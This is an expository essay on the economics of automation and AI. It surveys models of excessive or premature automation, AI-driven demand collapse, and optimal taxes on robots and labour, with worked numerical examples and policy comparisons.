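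The inefficiency appears only when changing occupation is slow enough, and credit tight enough, that displaced workers reach their borrowing limit. If workers could borrow freely, they would spread the loss over many years and care only about the total value of their income. If they could change occupation at once, their income would be lower than before but roughly flat, so borrowing wouldn't help them.

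A firm in the model automates until a little more automation would add nothing to its value:

Σ *Qₜ* × Δ*ₜ* = 0

Here Δ*ₜ* is the extra output in year *t*, after costs, and *Qₜ* is the market value today of one unit of income in year *t*. The gains grow over time, because displaced workers need time to become productive elsewhere. To a worker at her borrowing limit, one unit in year *t* is worth only:

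*e*^(−ρ*t*) × *u′*(*cₜ*) ÷ *u′*(*c₀*)

where ρ is her impatience, *cₜ* is her spending in year *t*, and *u′* is the value to her of a little more spending. She expects to be better off later, so this is less than *Qₜ*. In the two-year example, one unit of income in the second year is worth 1 on the market but only 0.2 to the translator who can't borrow. Firms use the market's figure because their investors aren't short of cash, and so they give too little weight to the early years, when automation hurts displaced workers most.

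Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can almost always make displaced workers better off without hurting other workers, as long as it can both tax automation and discourage displaced workers from changing occupations. A small tax on automation raises displaced workers' pay early on. Discouraging some of them from moving to the other occupation protects pay there. Displaced workers give up some later income, but they value the early income more.

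In the model, even a government with no preference for equality would tax automation. This government weights the two groups so that a permanent transfer from one to the other counts as neither good nor bad, and only the timing of income matters. The usual argument for taxing robots, by contrast, accepts some waste in order to redistribute income.

The case for the tax is temporary. Once displaced workers have moved to new occupations, their income stops rising and they have no reason to borrow. New workers choose their occupation freely, which evens out pay across occupations. Workers and firms then value future income the same way, so firms choose the right amount of automation without a tax. The best policy delays automation but leaves its long-run level unchanged.

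### How much slower, and how much better

For their estimates, Beraja and Zorzi used a richer model with unemployment benefits, income tax and savings. They matched it to the United States from 1980, when about 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, pay in automated occupations eventually falls about 36% below pay in other occupations, and half of the gap (in logarithms) opens within 15 years. About a third of people in the model have almost no savings.

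Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its long-run level without a tax, and 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade, and is close to zero by year 25. The table gives the effects on welfare as equivalent changes in consumption.

| Group | Effect of the tax |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
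| Other workers | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Total | +0.20% |

The estimates leave out the second tool because programmes that steer people between jobs have a mixed record. The tax alone leaves some people worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. It increases the weighted total, much as a change that passes the potential compensation test can.

Beraja and Zorzi's evidence that there is a gain is stronger than their evidence for its size. The total gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when they change assumptions about savings, job mobility and how fast machines wear out. However, their 2022 draft reported a gain of 4%, or about 6% for a government that also valued equality. The published model tracks how wages in different occupations have actually diverged, and the gain would be larger if they had diverged faster.

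### Workers who stay too long

Borrowing limits can also keep people in declining occupations. Wacks (2024), in *Labor Market Polarization with Hand-to-Mouth Households*, treats changing occupations as an investment, because people often accept lower pay at first for higher pay later.

This example of his two-period model uses invented salaries. A new bookkeeper can earn 40,000 in the first period and 60,000 in the second, once she has experience. If she becomes a teacher instead, she earns 32,000 and then 75,000. Teaching pays 7,000 more in total, so she chooses it if she can borrow at no interest. If she can't borrow, she stays in bookkeeping, because the extra 8,000 in the first period matters too much to her. By the time teaching pays better from the first day, she has spent years gaining experience in bookkeeping instead of teaching.

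American survey data fit this explanation. Wacks found that 58% of people who moved from routine to manual work took a pay cut at first, as did 42% of those who moved to professional and managerial work. After ten years, both groups had gained more than those who stayed. About 35% of households headed by a routine worker had very little money available at short notice. These workers were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely than other routine workers to leave routine work within two years. Wacks treats this as a correlation, since people who never intend to change jobs may also see less need to save.

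In his full model, the share of Americans in professional and managerial work would have been 2 to 3 percentage points higher between 1980 and 2020 if everyone had chosen jobs as people with ample savings do. Paying $420 a month to experienced routine workers who move into such jobs raises welfare by 0.15%. A $10,000 loan raises it by only 0.06%, partly because some borrowers then return to routine work. Highly skilled workers lose under both policies because they pay more tax and face more competition.

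Wacks wants workers to move faster, while Beraja and Zorzi want slower automation. These aims are compatible, but the two models differ on whether workers without savings move too little or too much. In Wacks's model, they move too little because they can't afford to move. In Beraja and Zorzi's, they move too much when retraining is short, because moving is the quickest way to raise their income. Wacks also takes the falling price of computers as given, so his model can't show whether slower automation would help.

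### Would better insurance or credit be enough?

Beraja and Zorzi accept in principle that a government should fix the missing insurance and credit instead of delaying useful machines. The inefficiency would disappear if workers could insure themselves before their occupation became automated, or if transfers could fully replace the missing loans. But they doubt that governments can do this, because officials would need to know who needs money and when, and the taxes that pay for the transfers could push other people to their borrowing limits.

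Ordinary social insurance is not enough in these estimates. The published model already includes unemployment benefits worth 40% of previous pay. In the 2022 draft, a $10,000 payment to each displaced worker did less good than slowing automation, because a single payment did little for people who stayed short of money for years. Combining the payment with the tax produced large gains. When people had much more savings, the gains from slowing automation fell substantially, which supports the objection, but they still exceeded the gains from the payment. These comparisons all come from the version with the 4% gain, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gains.

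The published version compares the tax with wage supplements. To benefit displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give each of them about $19,000 on average, or $1.1 trillion in total. If it also taxed other workers by as much as they would lose from slower automation, it would still be $923 billion short. Supplements are therefore expensive for the government, but most of the $1.1 trillion is a transfer rather than a use of resources. A government could also recover some of its money by lending to workers and collecting repayments through the tax system, as Australia does with students. Wacks's results suggest that such loans would help only modestly unless they depended on the worker staying in the new occupation.

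Delay also hurts consumers, who pay the higher price for as long as a tax keeps the machine out. It does little harm in Beraja and Zorzi's model, partly because automation raises consumption by only 5.3% over 40 years. If AI brings much larger gains, postponing them will do more harm. But if AI also lowers displaced workers' pay faster than earlier automation did, the benefit of delay will be larger too.

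The efficiency case for delay also depends on how long workers take to move to better jobs, and it is strongest when recovery is slow but likely. Workers who can move immediately have no reason to borrow, and neither do those who can never move, because they expect no higher income later. If AI lowers the value of so many skills that displaced workers have no better jobs to move to, this argument for slowing it down no longer applies, even though those workers are worse off than ones who can move. They would need income support rather than temporary help until they find a better-paid job.

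Beraja and Zorzi expect their argument to apply more to industrial robots, automated tills and self-driving vehicles, which tend to replace people with small savings. AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. AI that replaces workers is also harder for tax officials to identify than a driverless taxi. Where a government already subsidises investment in machines, as the United States does, Beraja and Zorzi would reduce the subsidy for automation while workers adjust, so their argument does not necessarily require a net tax.

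## Whether automation can destroy the demand for its own output

A worker who loses her job to a machine and can't borrow has to cut her spending, and the businesses she bought from lose sales. If machines displace enough people at once, firms might be able to produce more than ever and still run short of customers. Workers and machines would then both sit idle, which can't happen in a competitive equilibrium.

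### A crisis set in 2028

The best-known recent version of this fear is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that the analysis firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. Brady (2026) names its authors as James Van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when AI has displaced much office work. In this scenario, American share prices have fallen 38% from their peak and unemployment has reached 10%, according to Capital Brief. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes the essay as a scenario and not a prediction.

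The story depends on two ideas. One is "Ghost GDP", output that official statistics count although the money it earns never reaches the wider economy. The other is a spiral in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by buying more AI. Citrini wrote that this spiral had no natural brake.

The essay unsettled investors enough that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Fortune covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Albrecht's reply in Economic Forces focused on the two ideas. He argued that there is no Ghost GDP, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. In the essay's scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%. The other ten percentage points go to owners of capital, who spend some of the money and save the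 rest, and their savings finance investment. Technology companies in Citrini's scenario also spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is also demand.

Albrecht argues that falling prices slow the spiral. If a software company loses revenue because its clients need fewer licences, those clients' costs fall. As office work becomes cheaper, buyers have money left for other things. He gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose.

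He is right about Ghost GDP. But output also equals income in a recession, so this accounting identity can't show whether a recession will happen.

### Say's law and the gap in it

Albrecht's argument resembles Say's law. In 1803, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that people produce things to buy other things, so the income from producing goods is always enough to buy them. In his view, an economy might make too many hats and too few shoes, but it can't make too much of everything. Ricardo agreed, while Thomas Malthus thought a general glut was possible.

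The law can fail because people save part of their income. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 and pays out 100 in income, of which people spend 80 and save 20. Firms can sell everything only if somebody invests 20, for example in new machines. If firms want to invest only 10, goods worth 10 are left over. Firms then cut production, incomes fall, and people save less. If people always save a fifth of their income, this continues until output is 50, when people save 10, the amount firms want to invest. Output still equals income and saving still equals investment, but at half the previous level.

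John Maynard Keynes made this argument famous in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). In a competitive equilibrium, the interest rate prevents the problem by falling until firms want to invest as much as people want to save. Cheaper software can't prevent it, because although buyers have money left to spend elsewhere, total spending still falls if they save that money and nobody invests it.

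Automation can therefore cause a general shortage of demand if it moves income to people who save more of it and the extra savings aren't invested. Models of demand collapse differ mainly in how this happens.

### Seven firms and their customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) asked why firms would replace workers if they could all foresee that this would destroy demand for their own products. Suppose seven firms share a market equally. Replacing one worker saves a firm 0.4 but removes 0.7 of spending from the market. The firm bears only a seventh of the lost spending, 0.1, so it gains 0.3. When all seven firms do the same, each saves 0.4 but loses 0.7 in sales.

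In the full model, each of *N* firms chooses the fraction α of its tasks to automate. A worker costs *w* per task and a machine costs *c*. The other quantities are:

- *s* = *w* − *c*, the saving on each automated task
- λ, the fraction of their income that workers spend on the firms' product
- η, the fraction of the lost wage that displaced workers recover through new jobs or transfers
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*, the spending that the market loses for each automated task

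Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so each further step adds an integration cost of *k*α. Leaving out a constant, a firm's profit per task is:

*s*α − ℓ × (average α of all firms) − *k*α²/2

A firm's own choice moves the average by only 1/*N* as much. It therefore automates until *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0. Someone choosing a single rate for all the firms, to make their joint profit as large as possible, would count the whole of ℓ. As long as both rates are between 0 and 1, this gives:

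- rate the firms choose: (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*
- rate with the highest joint profit: (*s* − ℓ)/*k*
- gap: ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *k* = 1 and *N* = 7. Then *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. The firms automate 65% of their tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%.

Foresight doesn't help, because a firm that holds back still loses the customers its rivals lay off. More competition widens the gap. A monopolist would choose 35%, and a very large number of firms would choose 70%. This dependence on competition distinguishes the mechanism from the borrowing limits in Beraja and Zorzi's model, which can make even a single firm automate too fast.

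More productive AI also widens the gap. Each firm hopes the extra output will win customers from its rivals, but when all firms expand, none gains market share. Falling wages discourage some automation by reducing the saving from it, but each firm still bears only a fraction of the lost sales it causes.

### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six policies against this gap. Their formulas give the following results for the example.

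| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share with the highest joint profit | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.8 | 69% | 60% | Partly |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | No |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | No |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | Partly |
| Four of the seven firms maximise their joint profit | 50% in those four, 65% in the others | 35% | No |
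| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | Yes |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the most profitable. Agreements between firms fail because each firm would do better by breaking them, and rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated.

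The tax works because it charges each firm ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per task, the amount of sales its rivals lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, so that η rises and the tax can fall. The tax authority would have to measure automation from payroll and purchasing records, and firms might move the work abroad.

The newsletter Forward Future criticizes the model for reducing a basic income to a constant, which then drops out of the firm's decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn that their result on basic income doesn't apply to every design. Payments that go only to displaced workers raise η and do narrow the gap.

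### Where the lost demand goes

No goods go unsold in the model, although the word "demand" suggests that some do. Each task yields one unit of output whether a person or a machine does it, and firms sell everything at the market-clearing price. When displaced workers buy less, the price falls and other people buy what those workers would have bought.

The model's equations show who these other people are. The illustration also includes a fixed 10 of spending from outside the firms' workforce. If each firm has one worker's worth of tasks, the seven firms together produce seven units:

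| Share automated | Price | Joint profit | Workers' income | Units workers buy | Units others buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.93 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 35% | 1.81 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 65% | 1.70 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that raising automation from 35% to 65% hurts both workers and owners, and the table shows the same result, although owners still earn slightly more at 65% than they did before automation. Profits fall by 0.3 and workers' income by 1.5, a combined loss of 1.8. But the lower price saves outside buyers 0.7, so the total loss is about 1.

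A loss of 1 is still waste, but weak demand doesn't explain it. Buyers gain what firms lose through the lower price, so ℓ cancels out of the total. That leaves the comparison from the translator example, between the cost of the machine and the value of what the worker does next. Here the machine costs 0.3 plus the cost of integrating it, and the displaced worker recovers 0.3. If that 0.3 is the value of her new work, even the first automated task brings society no gain, and each further one brings a loss. The same would be true if workers never bought the firms' product. The formula would then show no gap, because ℓ would be zero, yet firms would automate 70% of tasks and waste even more.

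A tax on automation would still help in this example, but the right rate would depend on how much income displaced workers lose, not on where they used to shop.

The 35% benchmark also resembles a cartel's target, because it is the rate that a monopolist, or all seven firms under a binding agreement, would choose. By limiting automation, the firms would keep the price at 1.81 instead of 1.70. An ordinary cartel keeps prices up by withholding goods, but this one would do it by continuing to employ workers who are also its customers, so the workers would benefit too. It would still aim for the highest joint profit, which is not the same as efficiency. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose this benchmark to show that even a planner who cared nothing for workers would want less automation. They also acknowledge that, when AI raises output, measuring welfare in money understates what consumers gain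 from lower prices.

Another objection follows from Albrecht's accounting: the basic model assumes that neither the firms' owners nor their AI suppliers spend anything on the firms' product. If owners spend half of their profits on it, as workers do with their wages, the share of tasks that firms automate falls only from 65% to 61%. If AI suppliers spend half of the 0.3 they receive per task on it, ℓ falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17.

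### A trap with a way out

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) respond to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas with a model in which the same technology can lead to either of two stable outcomes. In the model, local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, all use AI already. Each firm can either keep a full team of specialists, who earn it a wider margin on every sale but cost the same however much it sells, or cut the team and pay an outside supplier for AI as orders come in.

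Suppose a firm with a full team pays 40 in wages and keeps 90% of its sales after paying for AI. A firm that automates pays 22 in wages and keeps 70%. Workers spend their wages nearby, so local sales are 100 per firm if every firm keeps its team and 80 if every firm automates.

| | Profit when sales are 100 | Profit when sales are 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | 50 | 32 |
| Firm automates | 48 | 34 |

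A firm does best to keep its team if the others keep theirs, and to automate if the others automate. Every firm prefers the first outcome, which gives it 50 instead of 34, but once all of them have automated, no firm can restore that outcome alone. If firms expect the market to shrink, their expectation can cause it to shrink.

The policies also differ in how long they must last. A tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has to last as long as displaced workers are losing income. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from firms that have automated to firms that keep their teams. Once the teams are back, the good outcome sustains itself and the payments stop.

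The trap depends on money leaving the region. Payments to the AI supplier disappear from local demand but become income elsewhere, and Banerjee and Wang count only the welfare of local workers and the firms' owners. The trap is a serious concern for a town or country that imports its AI. Money cannot leave the world as a whole, so a global collapse would need another cause.

### Owners who already have enough

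One possible cause of weak demand is that the machines' owners already have all they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Then machines take over the coconuts too, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day even though its machines could produce 10,000.

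His model leaves out investment at first, so firms produce only what people consume:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is spending that doesn't depend on income. The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra unit of income that a person spends. Imas sets it at 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. With a labour share of 0.60, the weighted average is 0.62. Baseline consumption of 38 then gives an output of 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

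Now suppose AI reduces the labour share to 0.05 and prices fall by 30%. The average propensity to consume drops to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output is 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

Investment could make up for the shortfall in demand, and a second version of Imas's model lets firms invest. To keep output at 100, they would have to invest more than half of it, compared with 15% before. If interest rates can't fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, output drops to about 37.

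Imas doubts that any of this will happen. He expects a more gradual transition in which people keep many tasks that call for trust or physical presence. He thinks people will keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and that savings will pay for developing them. He also expects governments to act long before the economy shrinks. But he considers output a poor measure of the harm, because workers could suffer badly even while output grows.

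The first of these reasons looks weak under his own formula. With baseline consumption at 40, output falls as soon as the labour share drops below 57%, only three points less than at the start. The new wants matter much more, because if lower prices doubled baseline consumption, output would hold steady even with a labour share of 5%.

Trammell's views give further reason to doubt that automation would destroy the demand for its own output. He expects inventors to keep creating new machine-made goods that people want, and if they do, owners will not run out of things they want to buy. He and Patel also expect the rich to save heavily and earn high returns, which requires their savings to be invested in productive machines. That future could be extremely unequal, but firms would not be short of customers.

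### The opposite problem, too little saving

In the models so far, people who receive more income save too much. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell and co-authors, finds that automation can also shrink an economy by reducing saving. In the model, as Imas summarises it, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Machines and software make goods such as corn, and people provide services that software can't, called prayers in the model.

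Suppose software starts to last longer. At first, programmers are in demand and output rises, because their work keeps its value. But old software accumulates and competes with new software. After a chess program beats every human player, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into services, pay falls in both kinds of work, and young people have less to save. Their savings finance the economy's machines, so the stock of machines shrinks and pay falls further.

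In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Wages fall by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. In the same simulation with a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

In this model, goods sell and interest rates adjust, but later generations inherit too few machines. The generation that owns assets when the technology arrives gains from it. The outcome is Pareto efficient because later generations could do better only at that generation's expense. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, and Imas thinks this gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to respond.

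### Slump or boom, depending on the central bank

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model saving, investment and interest rates together in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, roughly the richest tenth, enjoy holding wealth for its own sake and so save much of their income. Automation raises the share of tasks that capital performs from 40% to 43%, which raises capital's share of income by the same amount. If everyone were employed, output would eventually rise by 10%.

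Suppose output starts at 100. Workers receive 60 and spend it all, and capitalists receive 40 and spend it on consumption and investment. Automation then raises capitalists' share of output from 40% to 43%, while the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. At that rate, capitalists still want to spend only 40. Since workers always spend all their income, all output is sold only if capitalists do the same, so capitalists' income must stay at 40. For 40 to be 43% of output, output must fall to about 93, which reduces workers' income from 60 to about 53.

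Firms expect weak sales, so cheaper production doesn't encourage them to invest more. Each firm gains by automating, but when many do, all firms may sell less, even those that automated.

Now suppose the technology is the same but the central bank keeps everyone employed. At first, firms invest more to build the machines they need, and workers' consumption drops. As machines accumulate, output rises to 110. Workers receive 57% of it, or about 63, more than the original 60.

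Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits on what a central bank can do. The first appears early, when automation has reduced the number of tasks that need people but has not yet raised productivity much. Firms will then keep everyone employed only if real wages fall. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through rising prices, and the central bank must accept either inflation or unemployment. This contradicts the common view that AI will lower inflation by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf attribute that view to Kevin Warsh, then a likely next chairman of the Federal Reserve.

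The second limit comes after the investment boom. Workers now receive a smaller share of income and capitalists save more, so full employment requires a lower interest rate. If that rate is below zero, the central bank cannot cut far enough and the economy falls into a slump after all.

This second result depends on how close to zero interest rates start. The model's equations imply that the real rate that keeps everyone employed falls by only about 0.8 percentage points in the long run. It goes below zero because Fornaro and Wolf start the return on safe bonds at 0.5%, and they don't let the actual real rate become negative. With inflation at 2%, a central bank could reach a real rate of −2% by cutting its rate to zero, which is lower than the example requires. A much larger fall in the labour share could still push the required rate below −2%.

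They also recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, with capitalists paying the cost. This makes workers cheaper for firms, which holds down prices, and gives more income to people who will spend it, so it eases both limits. At full employment, however, the extra consumption takes resources away from investment, so a subsidy of the wrong size could slow productivity growth.

Fornaro and Wolf show that the 10% gain will happen only if somebody makes sure that spending keeps up with what the economy can produce. They do not predict a slump. They call their numbers highly speculative and note that if AI speeds up scientific discovery, investors who expect faster growth may spend more.

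### How close is the United States?

*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two scenarios for an economy in which people differ in skill and wealth. In one, automation lowers output by 22% and consumption by 51%. In the other, it raises output by 44% and consumption by 18%, although low-skilled people with little wealth consume less than before.

In the bad scenario, output falls because Bayraktar assumes that AI makes existing equipment obsolete, reduces the work that goes into production, and pushes people down into low-skilled jobs. Despite the paper's title, weak demand isn't the cause, since interest rates and wages adjust until every market clears. If AI instead helps people move up, consumption at the same level of automation is nearly twice as high. Bayraktar says the difference between the scenarios should not be attributed to demand alone, and that the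 index used to judge them, which gives extra weight to low-skilled workers' pay, is not a measure of welfare.

The paper ends with a rough test for the United States. For each dollar that AI adds to capital income, shareholders spend an extra 1.6 cents on consumption. The figure is low because the rich own most shares and spend very little of any gain. Bayraktar adds 0.5 cents for workers who benefit from AI and subtracts 2.5 cents for workers who lose, which leaves a shortfall of about 0.4 cents. This would put the country slightly on the bad side of the line between the two scenarios.

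However, the two figures for workers are assumptions, and raising the 0.5 cents to 0.9 reverses the conclusion. The test also counts only consumption and workers' pay. It omits investment, where a shareholder's other 98 cents would have to go for Say's law to hold.

### What a collapse would look like

A collapse in demand requires four conditions at once. Income must shift quickly and on a large scale from people who spend it to people who don't. Those people must also fail to invest it, because they see nothing worth building or expect no buyers. Interest rates must be unable to fall far enough to make them invest, and governments must do nothing to replace the missing spending. Each condition is possible, and rich countries met most of them for other reasons after the 2008 financial crisis. In the models, the combination looks possible but avoidable.

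Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a sign that automation is destroying demand for its own output. Layoffs alone would not be enough, because they also happen when automation is efficient, but cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Profits could also fall because new rivals with cheap AI undercut established firms, in which case buyers would gain. Total spending would help to tell the two causes apart. When competition lowers prices, people buy more, whereas when demand is collapsing they buy less even as prices fall.

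Other signs would be idle machines, falling investment, and interest rates near zero while unemployment stays high. Benzell's mechanism would instead produce scarce machines and high returns for their owners. Inflation would be an ambiguous sign, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model prices rise at first even under a policy that prevents the slump.

The American figures that Bayraktar collects for early 2026 show one of the conditions but not the others. Output per hour was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, while real hourly pay fell by 0.5% in the first quarter, so workers were not receiving much of the gain. But spending on equipment rose at a yearly rate of 17%, and spending on data centres by more than 22%. Patel noted that the rent of older AI chips had risen over three years, which also suggests that machines were not standing idle. The danger would grow if this investment stopped before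 workers' incomes had caught up, because investment is now much of what keeps demand in line with output.

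## Taxes, transfers and wider ownership as corrections

Rents and borrowing limits can make a tax on automation efficient, because firms may otherwise automate too much or too fast. But people more often propose the tax as a way to share the gains. Economists have long argued that a government that wants displaced workers to have more should instead tax people's incomes or spending and let firms choose their machines freely.

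### The case for leaving machines untaxed

The argument relies on the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under the theorem, a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods firms use to make other goods, even to raise a lot of revenue or redistribute a lot of income.

Suppose a machinist earns 100 a day and an engineer earns 200. Factories then start to use robots, which replace machinists but need engineers. The machinist's pay drops to 80 and the engineer's rises to 240, so together they earn 320 instead of 300. A tax high enough to stop factories from using robots would restore the old wages but lose the extra 20. The government could instead allow the robots, collect 40 in tax on the engineer's pay and add 20 to the machinist's. Both would take home as much as before, and the government would have 20 left to share between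 them.

The proof generalises this example. People decide what to buy and how much to work by looking at prices and wages after tax. If the government can set a separate tax on every good and every kind of work, it can hold these after-tax prices steady while the prices that firms face change. It can therefore abolish a tax on machines without changing what anyone buys or how much anyone works. Firms then produce more with the same labour, and the government can use the extra output to make everyone better off. A tax system that includes a tax on machines therefore can't be the best one available. (The proof also assumes competitive markets and no untaxed pure profits.)

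### When tax rates cannot differ between occupations

The theorem requires one tax rate for machinists and another for engineers, even when they earn the same amount. Actual income taxes depend on earnings, regardless of occupation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) shows that a tax on robots can be worthwhile under such income taxes.

The government can still tax high incomes more heavily than low ones, but high earners can respond by working less. In the example, the engineer earns 240 in an eight-hour day, so she can earn the machinist's 80 in 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the government pays a generous supplement to anyone who earns 80, some engineers will cut their hours and collect it. This limits how generous the supplement can be.

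Now suppose that a tax leads factories to use fewer robots, so that the machinist earns 90 and the engineer 225. An engineer who wants to match the machinist's income must work 3 hours and 12 minutes. Fewer engineers will find this attractive, so the government can afford to give machinists more. But the economy loses 5 a day in output.

The tax helps only because robots change machinists' pay relative to engineers' pay. If engineers did the same work as machinists, only faster, robots would lower both groups' pay in the same proportion, and taxing robots would not close the gap. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government should not interfere with production in that case. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this conclusion can fail when the groups do different kinds of work.

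Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 for a different reason: to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to make up.

### How high a robot tax should be

In the same model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before their careers start and can never switch. Robots become cheaper every decade. The best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then drops to zero, because the routine workers who chose their occupation before robots started getting cheaper have retired. Later generations can still choose, and better pay for routine work would attract more of them into it.

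This plan is hard to keep to. In every decade, some routine workers can no longer switch, so the government would like to renew the tax to help them. If young people expect it to do so, more of them will choose routine work.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most assumptions about how factories use robots. Their formula uses the effect of robots on wages, which economists can observe. For each point in the wage distribution, it multiplies four quantities, and the tax is the sum of the results:

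*t* = Σ τ × (earnings ÷ spending on robots) × (ε*ᴴ* ÷ (1 + ε*ᴹ*)) × *g*

Here *t* is the tax rate on robots and τ is the income tax rate on an extra dollar of pay. Both ε*ᴴ* and ε*ᴹ* measure how strongly working hours respond to wages, but only ε*ᴹ* includes people's tendency to work less when they are richer. The last term, *g*, is the percentage by which wage gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1%.

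Costinot and Werning derive the formula by imagining a few additional robots and an income tax adjustment that keeps well-being the same at every level of the wage distribution. Where robots have widened wage gaps, this adjustment leads people to work less, so the government collects less income tax. The firm that bought the robots ignores this loss, and the robot tax charges it for the loss. Since well-being doesn't change at any level, the formula doesn't depend on how much the government cares about equality.

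They applied the formula to American industrial robots, using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1990 to 2007. Total earnings were 245 times spending on robots, and a 10% increase in the number of robots widened wage gaps by only about 0.05% on average. With both ε*ᴴ* and ε*ᴹ* at 0.5, the tax comes to 4.28%. If ε*ᴹ* is zero, the third term rises from a third to a half and the tax rises to 6.42%. The 2018 version gave a range of 1% to 3.7%, according to MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019). Dizikes (2022) repeated that range in *Should we tax robots?* when a journal published the paper.

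In a simple version of the model, the best tax on robots falls as robots improve, even though inequality rises, because each additional robot increases it by less. Costinot and Werning also state in their 2018 abstract that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has only these limited taxes.

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that the best policy changes in the opposite direction, from a subsidy while robots are expensive to a tax as they become cheaper. Thuemmel's model also includes low-paid manual workers whom robots don't replace. A robot tax that raises routine workers' pay brings it closer to professionals' pay but can move it further above manual workers' pay, which may help explain why the answer changes.

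Most of the benefit comes from reforming the income tax, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. Thuemmel finds that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing to that benefit. In a numerical example by Costinot and Werning, the best tax on machines never exceeds 5.4% if the government can also choose the income tax. If the income tax is fixed, the best policy ranges from an 11% subsidy to a 126% tax, depending on how much the government values equality. Even these large interventions do far less good than reforming the income tax would.

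These papers weaken the argument that inequality by itself calls for a large robot tax, although their estimates are for industrial robots, and AI may affect wages very differently. They don't refute the earlier arguments for slowing automation, because they leave out rents and borrowing limits.

### Which taxes remain when wages shrink

Relying on the income tax becomes harder if AI greatly reduces the share of income that workers earn. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise:

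largest labour-tax revenue ÷ total output = *s* ÷ (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) With ε at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
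| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25% of national output in tax. If the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on labour could raise that much. Revenue might still grow in absolute terms if output grew fast enough, but the government would have less to spend relative to the size of the economy.

Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks fears about the tax base are overstated and opposes changing it in anticipation. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, point out that most rich countries tax labour income more heavily than capital income, so growth from AI may not raise much revenue. Governments can prepare without settling this dispute. Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxes on labour and on consumption have fairly similar effects in today's economy,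 so a shift towards consumption taxes would do little harm even if wages held up.

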